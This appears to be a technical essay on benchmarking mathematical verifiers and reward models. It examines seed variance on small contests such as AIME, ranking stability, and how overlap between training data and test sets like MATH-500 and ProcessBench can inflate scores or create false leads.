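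The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure seems too high for AIME, because the standard deviation on 30 problems cannot exceed 9.1 points if the answers within a run are independent. In the paper's main results, which use ten seeds, the largest value for AIME 2024 is 8.9, and most are between 3 and 7. The 15 points are probably the gap between the highest and lowest runs.

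Even the smaller values can disrupt a ranking. A small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. DeepScaleR, a version with further training, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. DeepScaleR was the only version of this model that Hochlehnert and colleagues judged to have improved robustly across benchmarks. Yet if each model had run only once, DeepScaleR would have scored no higher than the original about one time in five. With ten runs each, the chance would be well under 1%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks.

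Running the same model on different computer clusters also changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. When two models were each tested with two evaluation programs, one scored 26.6% with both, while the other scored 22.2% with the first and 17.7% with the second. The gap between the models therefore doubled, from 4.4 to 8.9 points. Those scores are averages over only three random seeds, so part of the change may be chance.

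These figures do not transfer directly to verifiers. For a reward model that returns only numbers, the random variation comes from which solutions are in the pool. The closest equivalent would be to draw a new pool for every run and rank the verifiers again. Yang and colleagues went part of the way by ranking the verifiers on a second AIME pool, and the order changed.

### The case for small contests

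Balunovic and colleagues, who run MathArena, are more confident in small tests. They point out that contests of this size have long been used to rank human participants. Their evidence comes from models that solve problems, with each model answering every problem four times. They also found signs that many models had trained on AIME 2024 problems.

The ranking uses a paired permutation test for every pair of models. The test randomly swaps the two models' results many times and counts how often the difference in scores is at least as large as the real one. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that beat it significantly. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it beats significantly.

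On AIME 2025, these intervals separate many of the 51 models. GPT-4o is 50th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51st, with no uncertainty in either rank. QwQ-32B-Preview is 44th or 45th. Balunovic and colleagues also found that AIME rankings had correlations above 80% with those from two university contests, HMMT and CMIMC. They concluded that a single contest generally represents overall performance well.

The conclusion is reasonable for models that differ this much. Their scores on AIME 2025 range from 3.3% to 95.0%, and even a noisy test will rank a model that solves one problem below a model that solves 28. The same intervals separate models much less clearly when scores are close. Nine models, with scores from 90.0% to 95.0%, have rank intervals that include first place, and one of them, GPT OSS 120B, could rank anywhere from 1st to 18th.

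Correlations also depend on how widely the models' scores are spread. The twelve models in MathArena's main table all scored above 83% on AIME. Calculated from the published scores, their rank correlation is only 0.63 between AIME and HMMT and 0.59 between AIME and CMIMC. GLM 4.5 was second of the twelve on AIME and ninth on CMIMC. Most comparisons of verifiers resemble this narrow group more than the full list. For example, the twelve verifiers in the Qwen team's main MATH table all score between 83.0% and 88.7%.

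The intervals are also too narrow for claims about new problems, because the permutation test treats the four answers to a problem as four independent pairs. Suppose two models do equally well on 28 problems, and on each of the other two the first model gets all four answers right and the second gets all four wrong. The test counts this as an 8–0 split and gives a p-value of 0.008. A test that swapped whole problems would give 0.5, because only two problems separate the models.

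The accuracy intervals have the same weakness. A model that scores 50% gets a margin of ±8.9 points, calculated as if its 120 answers were independent. If the correlation within problems is one third, as in Miller's example, the margin should be ±12.6 points.

MathArena's approach is sound for the narrower question of which model does better on these particular 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues also sampled 100 solutions per problem from four models and found that averages of four answers varied little. That experiment reused the same problems, so it too supports the narrower claim. Combining contests better reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. Over four contests with 130 problems in total, GPT-5's rank interval narrowed from 1st–9th to 1st–4th.

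### A stable order can still be wrong

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a ranking of models stabilizes as the number of runs grows. They ran 20 models 80 times on each of four 30-problem contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. Individual scores varied widely between runs. LIMO-v2, for example, solved between 10 and 21 of the AIME 2025 problems.

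Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Ranking the models by their accuracy in one AIME 2024 run gave an average tau of about 0.76 with the order from all 80 runs. Ignoring ties, that means about 23 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With one run on all four contests together, tau was 0.865, or about 13 wrong pairs. These counts don't include the effect of which problems happened to be set, because the 80-run order comes from the same problems.

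The paper also tested 72 ways of turning results into a ranking, including voting rules and the rating systems used in chess. With 80 runs, most methods produced nearly the same order. On AIME 2024, their average tau with the order by accuracy was 0.94, and 20 of the other 71 methods reproduced that order exactly. A few voting rules differed much more, with tau as low as 0.68. For most methods, collecting more runs therefore improved the ranking more than choosing a better formula did.

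Two ranking methods can produce different rankings however many runs there are, because they measure different things. Hariri and colleagues construct an example with three models and eight problems in which average accuracy puts one model first, while a standard method based on head-to-head wins puts another first. Repeating the same results any number of times changes neither ranking.

One of their experiments used a verifier to rank generators, but it did not compare verifiers. For 11 of the models, they tried eight scoring schemes that drew on signals such as answer format, the model's confidence and a verifier's judgments. They then checked how well each scheme's ranking from one run matched its own ranking from 80 runs and the ranking by correct answers from 80 runs.

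The verifier-only scheme was the most consistent with itself (a tau of 0.897) and the least consistent with the correct answers (0.824, and only 0.734 on BrUMO alone). Hariri and colleagues attribute this to systematic bias in the extra signals, which makes the ranking more stable but moves it further from the order by correctness. A comparison of verifiers can have the same fault. If every pool comes from one generator that happens to suit one verifier, that verifier will keep ranking first in new runs, and the agreement between runs will not show that another generator would change the order.

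## Where training and test problems overlap, and how overlap is detected

A verifier can also stay at the top of a ranking because of overlap, meaning that test problems, or their answers or solutions, appear in training data. Suppose a verifier has memorised that the answer to the number-base problem is 70. It can then do the easier task of an answer checker, giving a high score to every candidate that ends in 70 without judging the reasoning. If it could do this on every problem, its best-of-N accuracy would equal pass@N, the highest score possible.

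Memorised answers help a verifier less when the test asks for the first wrong step. In the MATH part of ProcessBench, 500 of the 1,000 solutions have a wrong final answer. A verifier could reject all 500 by matching answers, but it would still have to locate each error. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of the first errors occur in the first four steps, usually before the answer appears. Answer matching would also accept the 94 solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step.

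### Five routes

Overlap is most direct when the verifier trains on labelled solutions to the test problem. How much it learns about the answer depends on the labels. An outcome reward model trained on 100 solutions per problem, like the one from Lightman and colleagues, gets many examples of right and wrong final answers. PRM800K has only about six solutions per problem, and about 14% of its solutions end in the correct answer. For most of the others, labelling stopped at the first mistake. A verifier trained on PRM800K would therefore learn more about the typical mistakes on a problem than about its answer. The labellers had the correct final answers, though, so the step labels still carry some information about them.

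Overlap can also come from the language model a verifier is built on. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, for example, built their verifiers from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which had trained on a great deal of text. If that text included a test problem and its answer, a generative verifier could write the answer from memory and compare it with the candidate solution's. A verifier that returns only numbers would have to make the comparison internally, so it is less certain to benefit.

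If the generator has memorised a problem but the verifier has not, more of the candidate solutions are correct. This can leave fewer problems with both correct and incorrect candidates and make it harder to tell a good verifier from a weak one. The verifier may also have memorised the same problems as the generator. In Qwen's main best-of-8 test, the generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model from which the team also trained its smaller verifiers.

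Near-copies of a test problem can help or mislead a verifier. If someone rewords the number-base problem but keeps its numbers, the answer is still 70, and the copy is as useful to the verifier as the original. If they change 97 to 98, b + 7 must divide 55, and the answer becomes 48, the only base that works. A verifier trained on that version may learn a useful method, but if it has linked the wording to the answer 48, it will score correct solutions to the original problem too low.

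Finally, researchers can use the test set to make design choices, even if the verifier never trains on it. The verifier's settings then suit those particular problems, although it has not learned their answers. For example, Zheng and colleagues set the acceptance threshold for the two Skywork verifiers to the value that gave the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. This favours those verifiers on GSM8K but not on the other three parts, where the threshold may even be a poor fit.

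### PRM800K and the MATH test problems

PRM800K is the most important case of overlap because so many verifiers train on it. OpenAI collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained its verifier between rounds. Because the same problems recurred across rounds, Lightman and colleagues worried about overfitting and moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set.

With about 75,000 labelled solutions in total, moving nine tenths of the MATH test set into training lowered the average from ten solutions per problem to about six. "Let's Verify Step by Step" leaves to future work the question of how quickly its methods overfit, so it is unclear whether the move was necessary.

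MATH-500, the part they held back, is a fair test as far as PRM800K is concerned. The full MATH test set is not. If a verifier trained on PRM800K succeeds on a share s of the problems it trained on and a share u of new ones, its score on all 5,000 is

0.9 × s + 0.1 × u

The score depends almost entirely on s, but anyone who wants to use the verifier on new problems needs to know u.

ProcessBench has the same problem, though less obviously. Zheng and colleagues took its MATH problems from the MATH test set and don't mention restricting them to MATH-500. If they sampled evenly from all 5,000 test problems, about 90% of the ones they chose are also in PRM800K. The solutions are different, but a verifier trained on PRM800K would still benefit from having been trained on the same problems.

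When Zheng and colleagues trained their own verifier on PRM800K, they avoided this overlap by removing every training sample whose problem also appears in ProcessBench. They do not report how many samples they removed, but it was probably a small share. The MATH part of ProcessBench has 1,000 solutions, so at most 1,000 different problems. About 900 of those would be in PRM800K, which is 7.5% of its 12,000 problems.

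Zhang and colleagues at Qwen also removed problems. They report that PRM800K had about 265,000 samples left "after deduplication against the test set", but they don't name the test set. It is unclear how many samples they removed, because their count matches neither the 800,000 step labels nor the 75,000 solutions that OpenAI counted. Their verifier has the same average F1 on ProcessBench, 56.5, as the one Zheng and colleagues trained, so the two are probably the same model and the test set was probably ProcessBench.

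If so, the ProcessBench score is free of this overlap, but the best-of-8 score may not be. The team lists the benchmark for the best-of-8 test only as MATH, and a test on all 5,000 problems would include many that remained in the training data.

PRMBench needs similar care because it adds errors to correct solutions from PRM800K. A verifier trained on PRM800K may have learned from the original version of a solution it is later tested on. The overlap is closer than in ProcessBench because most of the steps match, as well as the problem.

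### An overlap statement from 2026

In an appendix on overlap in their September 2026 paper, Gan and colleagues correctly note that MATH-500 is separate from PRM800K by construction. They also removed duplicate solutions from PRM800K by comparing training solutions with one another, which does not remove any test problems.

The appendix does not discuss overlap with ProcessBench, which they also used to test their verifier. They trained on a random fifth of PRM800K, which may seem to limit the overlap, but a problem with six solutions has a good chance of keeping at least one:

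1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

If PRM800K covers 90% of the ProcessBench MATH problems, about two thirds of them would still be in the training data. That share would be lower if some problems had many more solutions than others.

Overlap could explain these results. On the MATH part, their verifier scored 71.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.3. On the other three parts, whose problems come from other test sets, Qwen's verifier scored higher. But Qwen's own paper reports a score of 77.6 for its verifier on the MATH part, so the apparent lead may instead come from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

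### Older contests and large collections

A training set can overlap with one test but not another. If a developer trains a verifier on every AIME exam from 1983 to 2023, the exams from 2024 onward are not in the training set. But MATH contains AIME problems from before 2021, and some of them may be in MATH-500. The developer would have to search the training set for those problems and remove them, even though the training set has no connection with PRM800K.

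Large collections make overlap harder to track. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites NuminaMath as the source of its AIME and AMC test problems. NuminaMath is a public collection of 860,000 competition problems with solutions, and other developers can use it for training. For their verifiers with continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each. Outsiders can search such a collection for test problems only if the developers publish it.

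Teams that reuse a dataset often rely on its makers to have filtered out test problems. Gan and colleagues did this with AceMath-RM, a large public set of marked solutions that supplied their right-or-wrong labels. This saves work, but any test problem the makers missed ends up in the training data of every verifier trained on the set.

### Searching for shared wording

Researchers usually detect overlap by choosing a length, such as eight words, and flagging any training text that shares a word sequence of that length with a test problem. A short length produces false alarms, because many unrelated problems contain phrases such as "find the sum of all positive integers", while a longer one misses copies with small edits.

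A few edits can hide a copy. A 20-word problem contains 13 sequences of eight words, and changing only the seventh and fourteenth words breaks all 13, because every sequence includes at least one of those two words. A complete rewording is even harder to catch. For example, the number-base problem could appear on a forum as a question about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which has the same answer but shares almost no words with the original.

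Formulas also make overlap harder to detect, because people can type the same one in several ways. Before training their verifiers, Lightman and colleagues trained the underlying models on MathMix, a set of about 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, more than half of it free-form discussion. They stripped out the formatting code and searched for sequences shared with the MATH test problems, but they don't strongly guarantee that they found every copy, because people post reworded problems online. They also think some MATH test problems were probably in the earlier pretraining data.

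"Let's Verify Step by Step" predicts that any remaining overlap would affect all its methods about equally, leaving the comparison between them mostly intact. This is plausible for its two large reward models, which both started from GPT-4 and trained on MathMix. The assumption is much less plausible for verifiers from different developers, which may start from models with very different training data. It is also doubtful when a reward model is compared with majority vote, which has no trained verifier that could have memorized test problems. The generator may have memorized some, however, and this can affect the vote.

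Lightman and colleagues also point to problems that their generator rarely solved but on which their process reward model still chose a correct solution. If the generator had memorised the answers, it should have solved these problems more often. This is good evidence that it had not memorised them, but it cannot rule out memorisation of problems the generator solved easily.

Researchers don't need to search for overlap if the test is newer than the model. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Seirênes* for three Qwen models that they trained further to solve problems. One came out in September 2024 and the other two in August 2025. AIME 2024 is older than all three models, AIME 2025 is newer than only the first, and AIME 2026 is newer than all of them. Release dates do not cover later training, so the test must also be newer than any data that a developer adds when turning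 such a model into a verifier.

### Asking a model to complete the problem

When a model's training data isn't public, researchers can test the model instead. Wu and colleagues cut off each problem after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and had language models continue it. They left out the chat formatting that normally marks a user's question and had the models always choose the most likely next token. They then measured how often the continuation exactly matched the missing text and how often it contained the correct answer.

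In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the part of the problem before 2²⁴ is mentioned, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words exactly and then solved the problem correctly, answering 7. Given the same opening, Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question about divisors.

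The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%. LiveMathBench here is a set of 100 problems from May 2025, after all three models were released.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
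| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mathematical skill cannot explain these results, because even a good mathematician could not guess the exact wording of so many unseen problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 40% of the text. The two AIME rows make the cleanest comparison, since the exams have the same format and similar difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six problems from 2024 and none from 2025, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

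The MATH-500 figures are especially important for verifiers because keeping these 500 problems out of PRM800K does not keep them out of the base model's training data. A verifier built on a Qwen model may therefore have an advantage on MATH-500 over one built on a Llama model, even if both are trained on the same labels.

### How far to trust the completion test

A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which did not exist when Meta released the model. Only a few words were missing, and contest problems often end in standard ways. Researchers therefore need new problems as a baseline, and should cut off enough text to make guessing hard.

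The test can also be too strict, because one different word counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues also measured partial similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78 on MATH-500, 55 on AIME 2024, and between 33 and 35 on the two newest sets.

The results for answers need more caution. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4%. But this version of Llama has no training in following instructions, and in the same set-up it answered only 1.6% correctly even with the full problem. The instruction-trained version, which is a better comparison, answered 43.6% correctly with the full text and 15.0% with 60% of it, so a correct answer to a truncated problem does not by itself show memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the starting point for Qwen's smaller verifiers, answered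 31.8% correctly with 60% of the text.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly when given their full text, and also answered four correctly when given only 80%, 60% or 40% of it. Averaged over 16 attempts with some randomness, it scored 18.3% with the full text and 14.2% with 40%. Much of its success on AIME 2024 therefore probably came from memory. On AIME 2025, its average fell from 6.9% with the full text to zero with 40%.

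A model with a low completion rate may still have memorised the test problems. Qwen3-14B-Base, which has had no chat training, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while the chat version, Qwen3-14B, completed only 7.4%. On AIME 2024, the rates were 33.3% and 0%. The chat version probably still has the problems memorised, but chat training teaches a model to respond to a prompt instead of continuing it, so the test may miss them.

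This test does not work on most process reward models, because their developers have replaced the part that produces text with one that produces scores, so researchers have to test the starting model instead, preferably its base version. The verifier from Gan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, whose chat version completed 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems and whose base version completed 21.8%. A high rate for the starting model shows only that it memorised the text of the problems, not whether a verifier built from it uses that memory when it scores a solution.

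## When overlap changes the result of a comparison

Overlap can raise every verifier's score and still leave their ranking correct. Lightman and colleagues expected this in their own comparison on MATH. Whether the ranking stays correct depends on what the verifiers have in common.

### The cancellation argument

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some test problems are in the training data.
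2. Each verifier has seen the same share of them.
3. Having seen a problem raises each verifier's success on it by the same amount.
4. Every score is therefore too high by the same amount, and the gaps between verifiers are right.

If the seen problems are no easier than the rest, overlap raises a verifier's best-of-N accuracy by

M × f × (s − u)

where M is the share of mixed problems, f is the share of those that the verifier has seen, and s and u are its success rates on seen and unseen mixed problems. The effects on two verifiers cancel if f × (s − u) is the same for both. Even if they don't cancel exactly, the order stays right as long as they differ by less than the true gap.

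Overlap can distort the gap between two verifiers even when both have seen the same share of the test problems. Suppose they succeed on 80% and 60% of unseen mixed problems, but both succeed on 95% of those they have seen. If each has seen a fifth of the problems, their overall rates are 83% and 67%. The better verifier still leads, but by 16 points instead of 20.

The premises are most plausible when the verifiers start from the same model and are trained on the same problems, as in the small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues, where only the labels differed. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) compares verifiers on three generators' solutions to MATH problems. Its new verifier and its own versions of two older methods were trained on the same data, so overlap should affect them similarly. The ready-made verifiers in the comparison were trained on other problems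 and solutions, so the argument does not apply to them.

Verifiers from different developers are unlikely to have had equal exposure to the test problems during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open language models, searched the models' training data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. The search found few matches, but it cannot detect paraphrases or translations. A verifier built on such a model could have clean training data for one test but not for another.

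Two verifiers with equal exposure to the test problems may not benefit equally. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that larger models are more sensitive to overlap than smaller ones. The kind of verifier may also matter. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that reasoning models prompted to check a solution sometimes solve the problem from scratch instead. Remembering the answer would help a model that does this, although in their tests such models often failed to give a usable verdict.

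A verifier that remembers a problem's answer from training could get better at choosing solutions in best-of-N but worse at finding errors. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares ways of labelling steps for training process reward models. Labels from a model that knew the correct answer led to an average F1 of 66.4 on ProcessBench, against 67.5 for labels from repeated votes on each step without the answer. The paper attributes this to a model with the answer tending to approve flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to reject sound steps in those that don't. A remembered answer might have the same effect, but the difference is only 1.1 points and the experiment did not involve memorised problems.

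### A false lead of two points

Suppose verifiers A and B are equally able, and each succeeds on 70% of mixed problems that were not in its training data. A test has 500 problems, of which 200 are mixed. B's training data contained 100 of the test problems, including 40 of the mixed ones, and B succeeds on 95% of those 40.

| Problems | Number | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates right | 150 | 150 | 150 |
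| Mixed, new to both | 160 | 112 | 112 |
| Mixed, seen by B | 40 | 28 | 38 |
| All candidates wrong | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 290 (58%) | 300 (60%) |

B leads by 2 points even though it is no better on new problems. The first and sixth of the twelve verifiers in the Qwen team's main MATH table are also 2 points apart. However, that pool may have a smaller share of mixed problems, which would shrink the false lead.

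Averaging over more runs with new solution pools reduces noise but doesn't remove B's lead, which settles at 2 points because B has still seen the same 100 problems. This lead is bias, and a larger test with the same share of overlapping problems makes it look more certain. If A and B disagree on 10% of 500 problems, the expected split is 30–20 in B's favor, which gives p = 0.20. On 5,000 problems, the expected split is 300–200, and p is below 0.0001.

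On AIME the effect could be larger, because a training set that includes one problem from a contest may well include them all. If 12 of 30 problems are mixed and B's training set includes all 12, the same success rates give B a false lead of three problems, or 10 percentage points.

Anyone who knew which problems B had seen could expose its false lead by leaving them out, because both verifiers score 58% on the other 400. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar check on Meta's own models, comparing the score on a whole test with the score on the part that has no text matching the training data. For MATH, a loose matching rule flagged a large share of the problems, but the models gained nothing measurable from them. Many of the matches may have been stock phrases, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every match inflates a score.

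### When the generator has seen the problems

Overlap between the generator's training data and the test problems affects every verifier, because they all choose from the same solutions. It is therefore less likely to make one verifier wrongly appear better than to hide a real difference between them.

In the earlier example of 30 problems, 12 of them mixed, verifiers that succeed on half and three quarters of the mixed problems get 15 and 18 right. If the generator has memorised six of the mixed problems and always solves them, the expected scores rise to 18 and 19.5. Both verifiers look better, and the gap between them halves from 10 percentage points to 5.

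Partial memory can instead add problems to the comparison. If the generator sometimes recalls the answer to a problem it would otherwise always get wrong, its candidates include both right and wrong answers, so the verifier's choice among them affects the score. Memory can also strengthen majority vote, because more candidates agree on the right answer, which makes verifiers look less useful than they would be on new problems.

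The danger is greater when researchers compare reward signals by training a generator with them. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin toss, as a worthless verifier's would be. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, and it also rose when they rewarded a wrong answer that the model often gave. The same rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

To find out whether memory was responsible, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 calculation steps. They trained the Qwen model on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. On these problems, correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. Someone who had tested only on MATH-500 could have concluded that a verifier that gives rewards at random is useful.

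Arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in more than being new to the model, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of memory. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the gain on MATH-500 to the model learning the expected answer format. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats improvement under random rewards as a sign of certain kinds of overlap, such as training on benchmark problems with the numbers changed.

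### A test on newer exams

Lightman and colleagues tested their argument on exams released after the pretraining data for their models was complete. The questions came from Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each method chose from 100 solutions to each question.

| Method | MATH-500 | Newer exams |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
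| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of new questions as 224, but the rows of its table add up to 234, and the overall score of 72.9% fits the larger number.

The order is the same on both tests. If overlap had produced the process reward model's lead on MATH-500, the lead should have shrunk on new questions. Instead it grew from 5.8 points to 9.1, even though there were fewer candidate solutions per question, which had meant a smaller lead on MATH-500. The new lead is about 21 questions. It would be statistically significant even if the two models' successes were independent and they disagreed on about 94 questions as a result.

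The order of the other two methods is much less certain. The outcome reward model did worse than majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams, by about eight questions in total, but better on the AMC questions, by about 14. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 22 questions, and a 14–8 split gives p = 0.29.

This is good evidence that overlap did not determine the main result of "Let's Verify Step by Step". It is weaker evidence for the cancellation argument in general, because the two reward models share a starting model and overlap should cancel in such comparisons. The new questions were also different in kind, with 105 of the 234 from chemistry and physics.

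### What comparisons of generators show

Most other evidence concerns models that solve problems. Balunovic and colleagues compared scores on AIME 2024, which many models could have trained on, with scores on AIME 2025. One exam may be harder than the other, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. If a model's 2025 score puts it at a certain percentile among students, its 2024 score should put it at about the same percentile that year.

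Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest that developers are less likely to include in training data. If the 40 points come from overlap, then overlap does not affect all models equally, and a model with that advantage could outscore much better ones.

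Researchers have also prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to act as a verifier, and Khalifa and colleagues saw it solve problems whose solutions it was supposed to check. It may therefore have an unfair advantage as a verifier on AIME 2024, but the year comparison does not test this.

The adjustment assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and students alike, which may not be true. In *Seirênes*, Zhang and colleagues measured a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters at 75.0% on AIME 2024, 60.6% on AIME 2025 and 75.1% on AIME 2026. The model is older than the 2026 exam, so it cannot have memorised those problems. Its lower score in 2025 suggests that those problems were unusually hard for it, and the 14-point drop from 2024 could have occurred without overlap. An excess of 10 points after adjustment is therefore weaker evidence of overlap than an excess of 40.

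A similar uncertainty affects *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026), in which a small DeepSeek model solved 58.5% of 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. The paper attributes the drop to difficulty, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the 2025 problems but was right all 11 times it finished. But a model may also finish sooner on problems it remembers, so the lower completion rate could reflect either harder problems in 2025 or memory of the older ones.

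Oladri and colleagues see slight evidence of memorization in the attempts that never finished, where the model still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older problems but none of the 19 new ones. However, if the true rate on new problems were also 6.6%, the model would miss all 19 about 27% of the time.

*MathConstruct* (2025), by contrast, reports a test in which the order of 12 models held when olympiad-style problems were reworded. Only o1-mini did noticeably better on the original wording, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and its rank did not change. That difference was not significant after a correction for testing 12 models. The problems were already variations on published ones, so there was probably little training overlap for the rewording to remove.

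In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. The model matched GPT-4 on the benchmark, so unequal overlap can completely overturn a ranking. Cases where the overlap is not deliberate are harder to interpret. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that "widely cited gaps shrink or flip" under controlled evaluation. But the controls also standardised prompts, the number of attempts and the length of answers, so overlap may explain only part of the change.

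### Direct measurements on verifiers

No published experiment appears to have trained the same verifier with and without the test problems and compared the results on MATH or AIME, so the 70% and 95% in the example above are assumptions.

PRMBench provides indirect evidence about the effect of overlap, because Song and colleagues built it by planting errors in solutions from both the training and test parts of PRM800K. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, a verifier trained on PRM800K, scored 52.0, and two other Llemma verifiers of the same size scored 50.5 and 50.3. Random labels would score 50. The verifier trained on PRM800K was not good at finding the planted errors despite its familiarity with the original solutions, and its lead of less than two points could also come from the quality of its training labels.

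The closest direct experiment used RewardBench, a general test of reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The RewardBench organisers then told them that roughly 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test. The researchers removed the matching pairs from the affected part of their data and retrained both models with the same settings.

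| Model | Overall, with overlap | Overall, without | Reasoning, with overlap | Reasoning, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 92.5 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| 27 billion parameters | 93.8 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 98.1 |

Removing the overlap unexpectedly raised the overall scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs differed from those that RewardBench rewards. If so, the models had been trained on test prompts with unhelpful labels. Similarly, training a mathematical verifier on a test problem should help only if the accompanying labels or solutions are mostly right.

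The overall gap between the two models barely changed, from 1.3 points to 1.2, as expected from the cancellation argument for models with the same training data. On reasoning, the smaller model went from 0.1 points ahead to 1.4 behind. The paper reports one score for each version, so that reversal may be due to chance.

A similar measurement on MATH would need no retraining. The 500 problems that OpenAI held out of PRM800K are a random sample, so they should be about as hard as the other 4,500 test problems. The difference between the two groups in the scores of a verifier trained on PRM800K would estimate the benefit of training on a problem, with a margin of error of about 4 points for scores near 78%.

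### Fresh problems or many problems

The safest way to avoid overlap is to use problems written after the models were built. A model's release date is a more reliable guide than its stated training cutoff, because the cutoff usually describes the pretraining text, and later training can add newer material. For example, Oladri and colleagues give July 2024 as the cutoff of their DeepSeek model, but that model was also trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

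A model with public weights cannot have been trained on a problem first published after those weights were released. But a company can keep updating a model that it offers only as an online service. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge this risk and limit it by testing models a few hours to a few days after a contest.

Problems in a new contest can resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to find similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. For the number-base problem, one of the eight, the match was a Quora question asking for which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A problem about a trapezoid with a circle inside it matched a tutoring question with different numbers, an area of 510 and a radius of 10, so a model that had seen it might know the method but not the answer.

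Balunovic and colleagues judged that the eight overlapping problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect their overall results. The overlap could matter more when AIME is used to compare verifiers, because that requires a generator that often fails. A weak generator is most likely to produce both correct and incorrect solutions on the easier problems. If it did so on all eight, a verifier that succeeded on 95% of them instead of 70% would get two more problems right, raising its score by almost 7 percentage points.

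An exam's date also protects against overlap only briefly. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, and all twelve models in MathArena's main table came out later that year. AIME 2026 is still safe for models released in 2025, but *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, has to rely on text searches instead. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that any fixed set of problems may eventually enter training data. A verifier published in late 2026 can still be free of overlap with AIME 2026 if its starting model and all its training data are older than the exam.

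Fresh problems come at most 30 at a time from the AIME, while MATH is large but old and widely copied. Choosing between them means weighing noise against bias. If two verifiers disagree on 10% of problems, the gap between them has a standard error of 5.8 points on 30 problems and 1.4 points on 500. Adding the false lead of 2 points from the example gives MATH-500 a typical total error of

√(1.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.4 points

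In this case the old test is still more accurate, despite its bias. The fresh test becomes more accurate only when the false lead exceeds about 5.6 points. With 40% of problems mixed and a benefit of 25 points on seen ones, a lead that large would require the share of the test seen by one verifier to be 56 percentage points higher than the share seen by the other.

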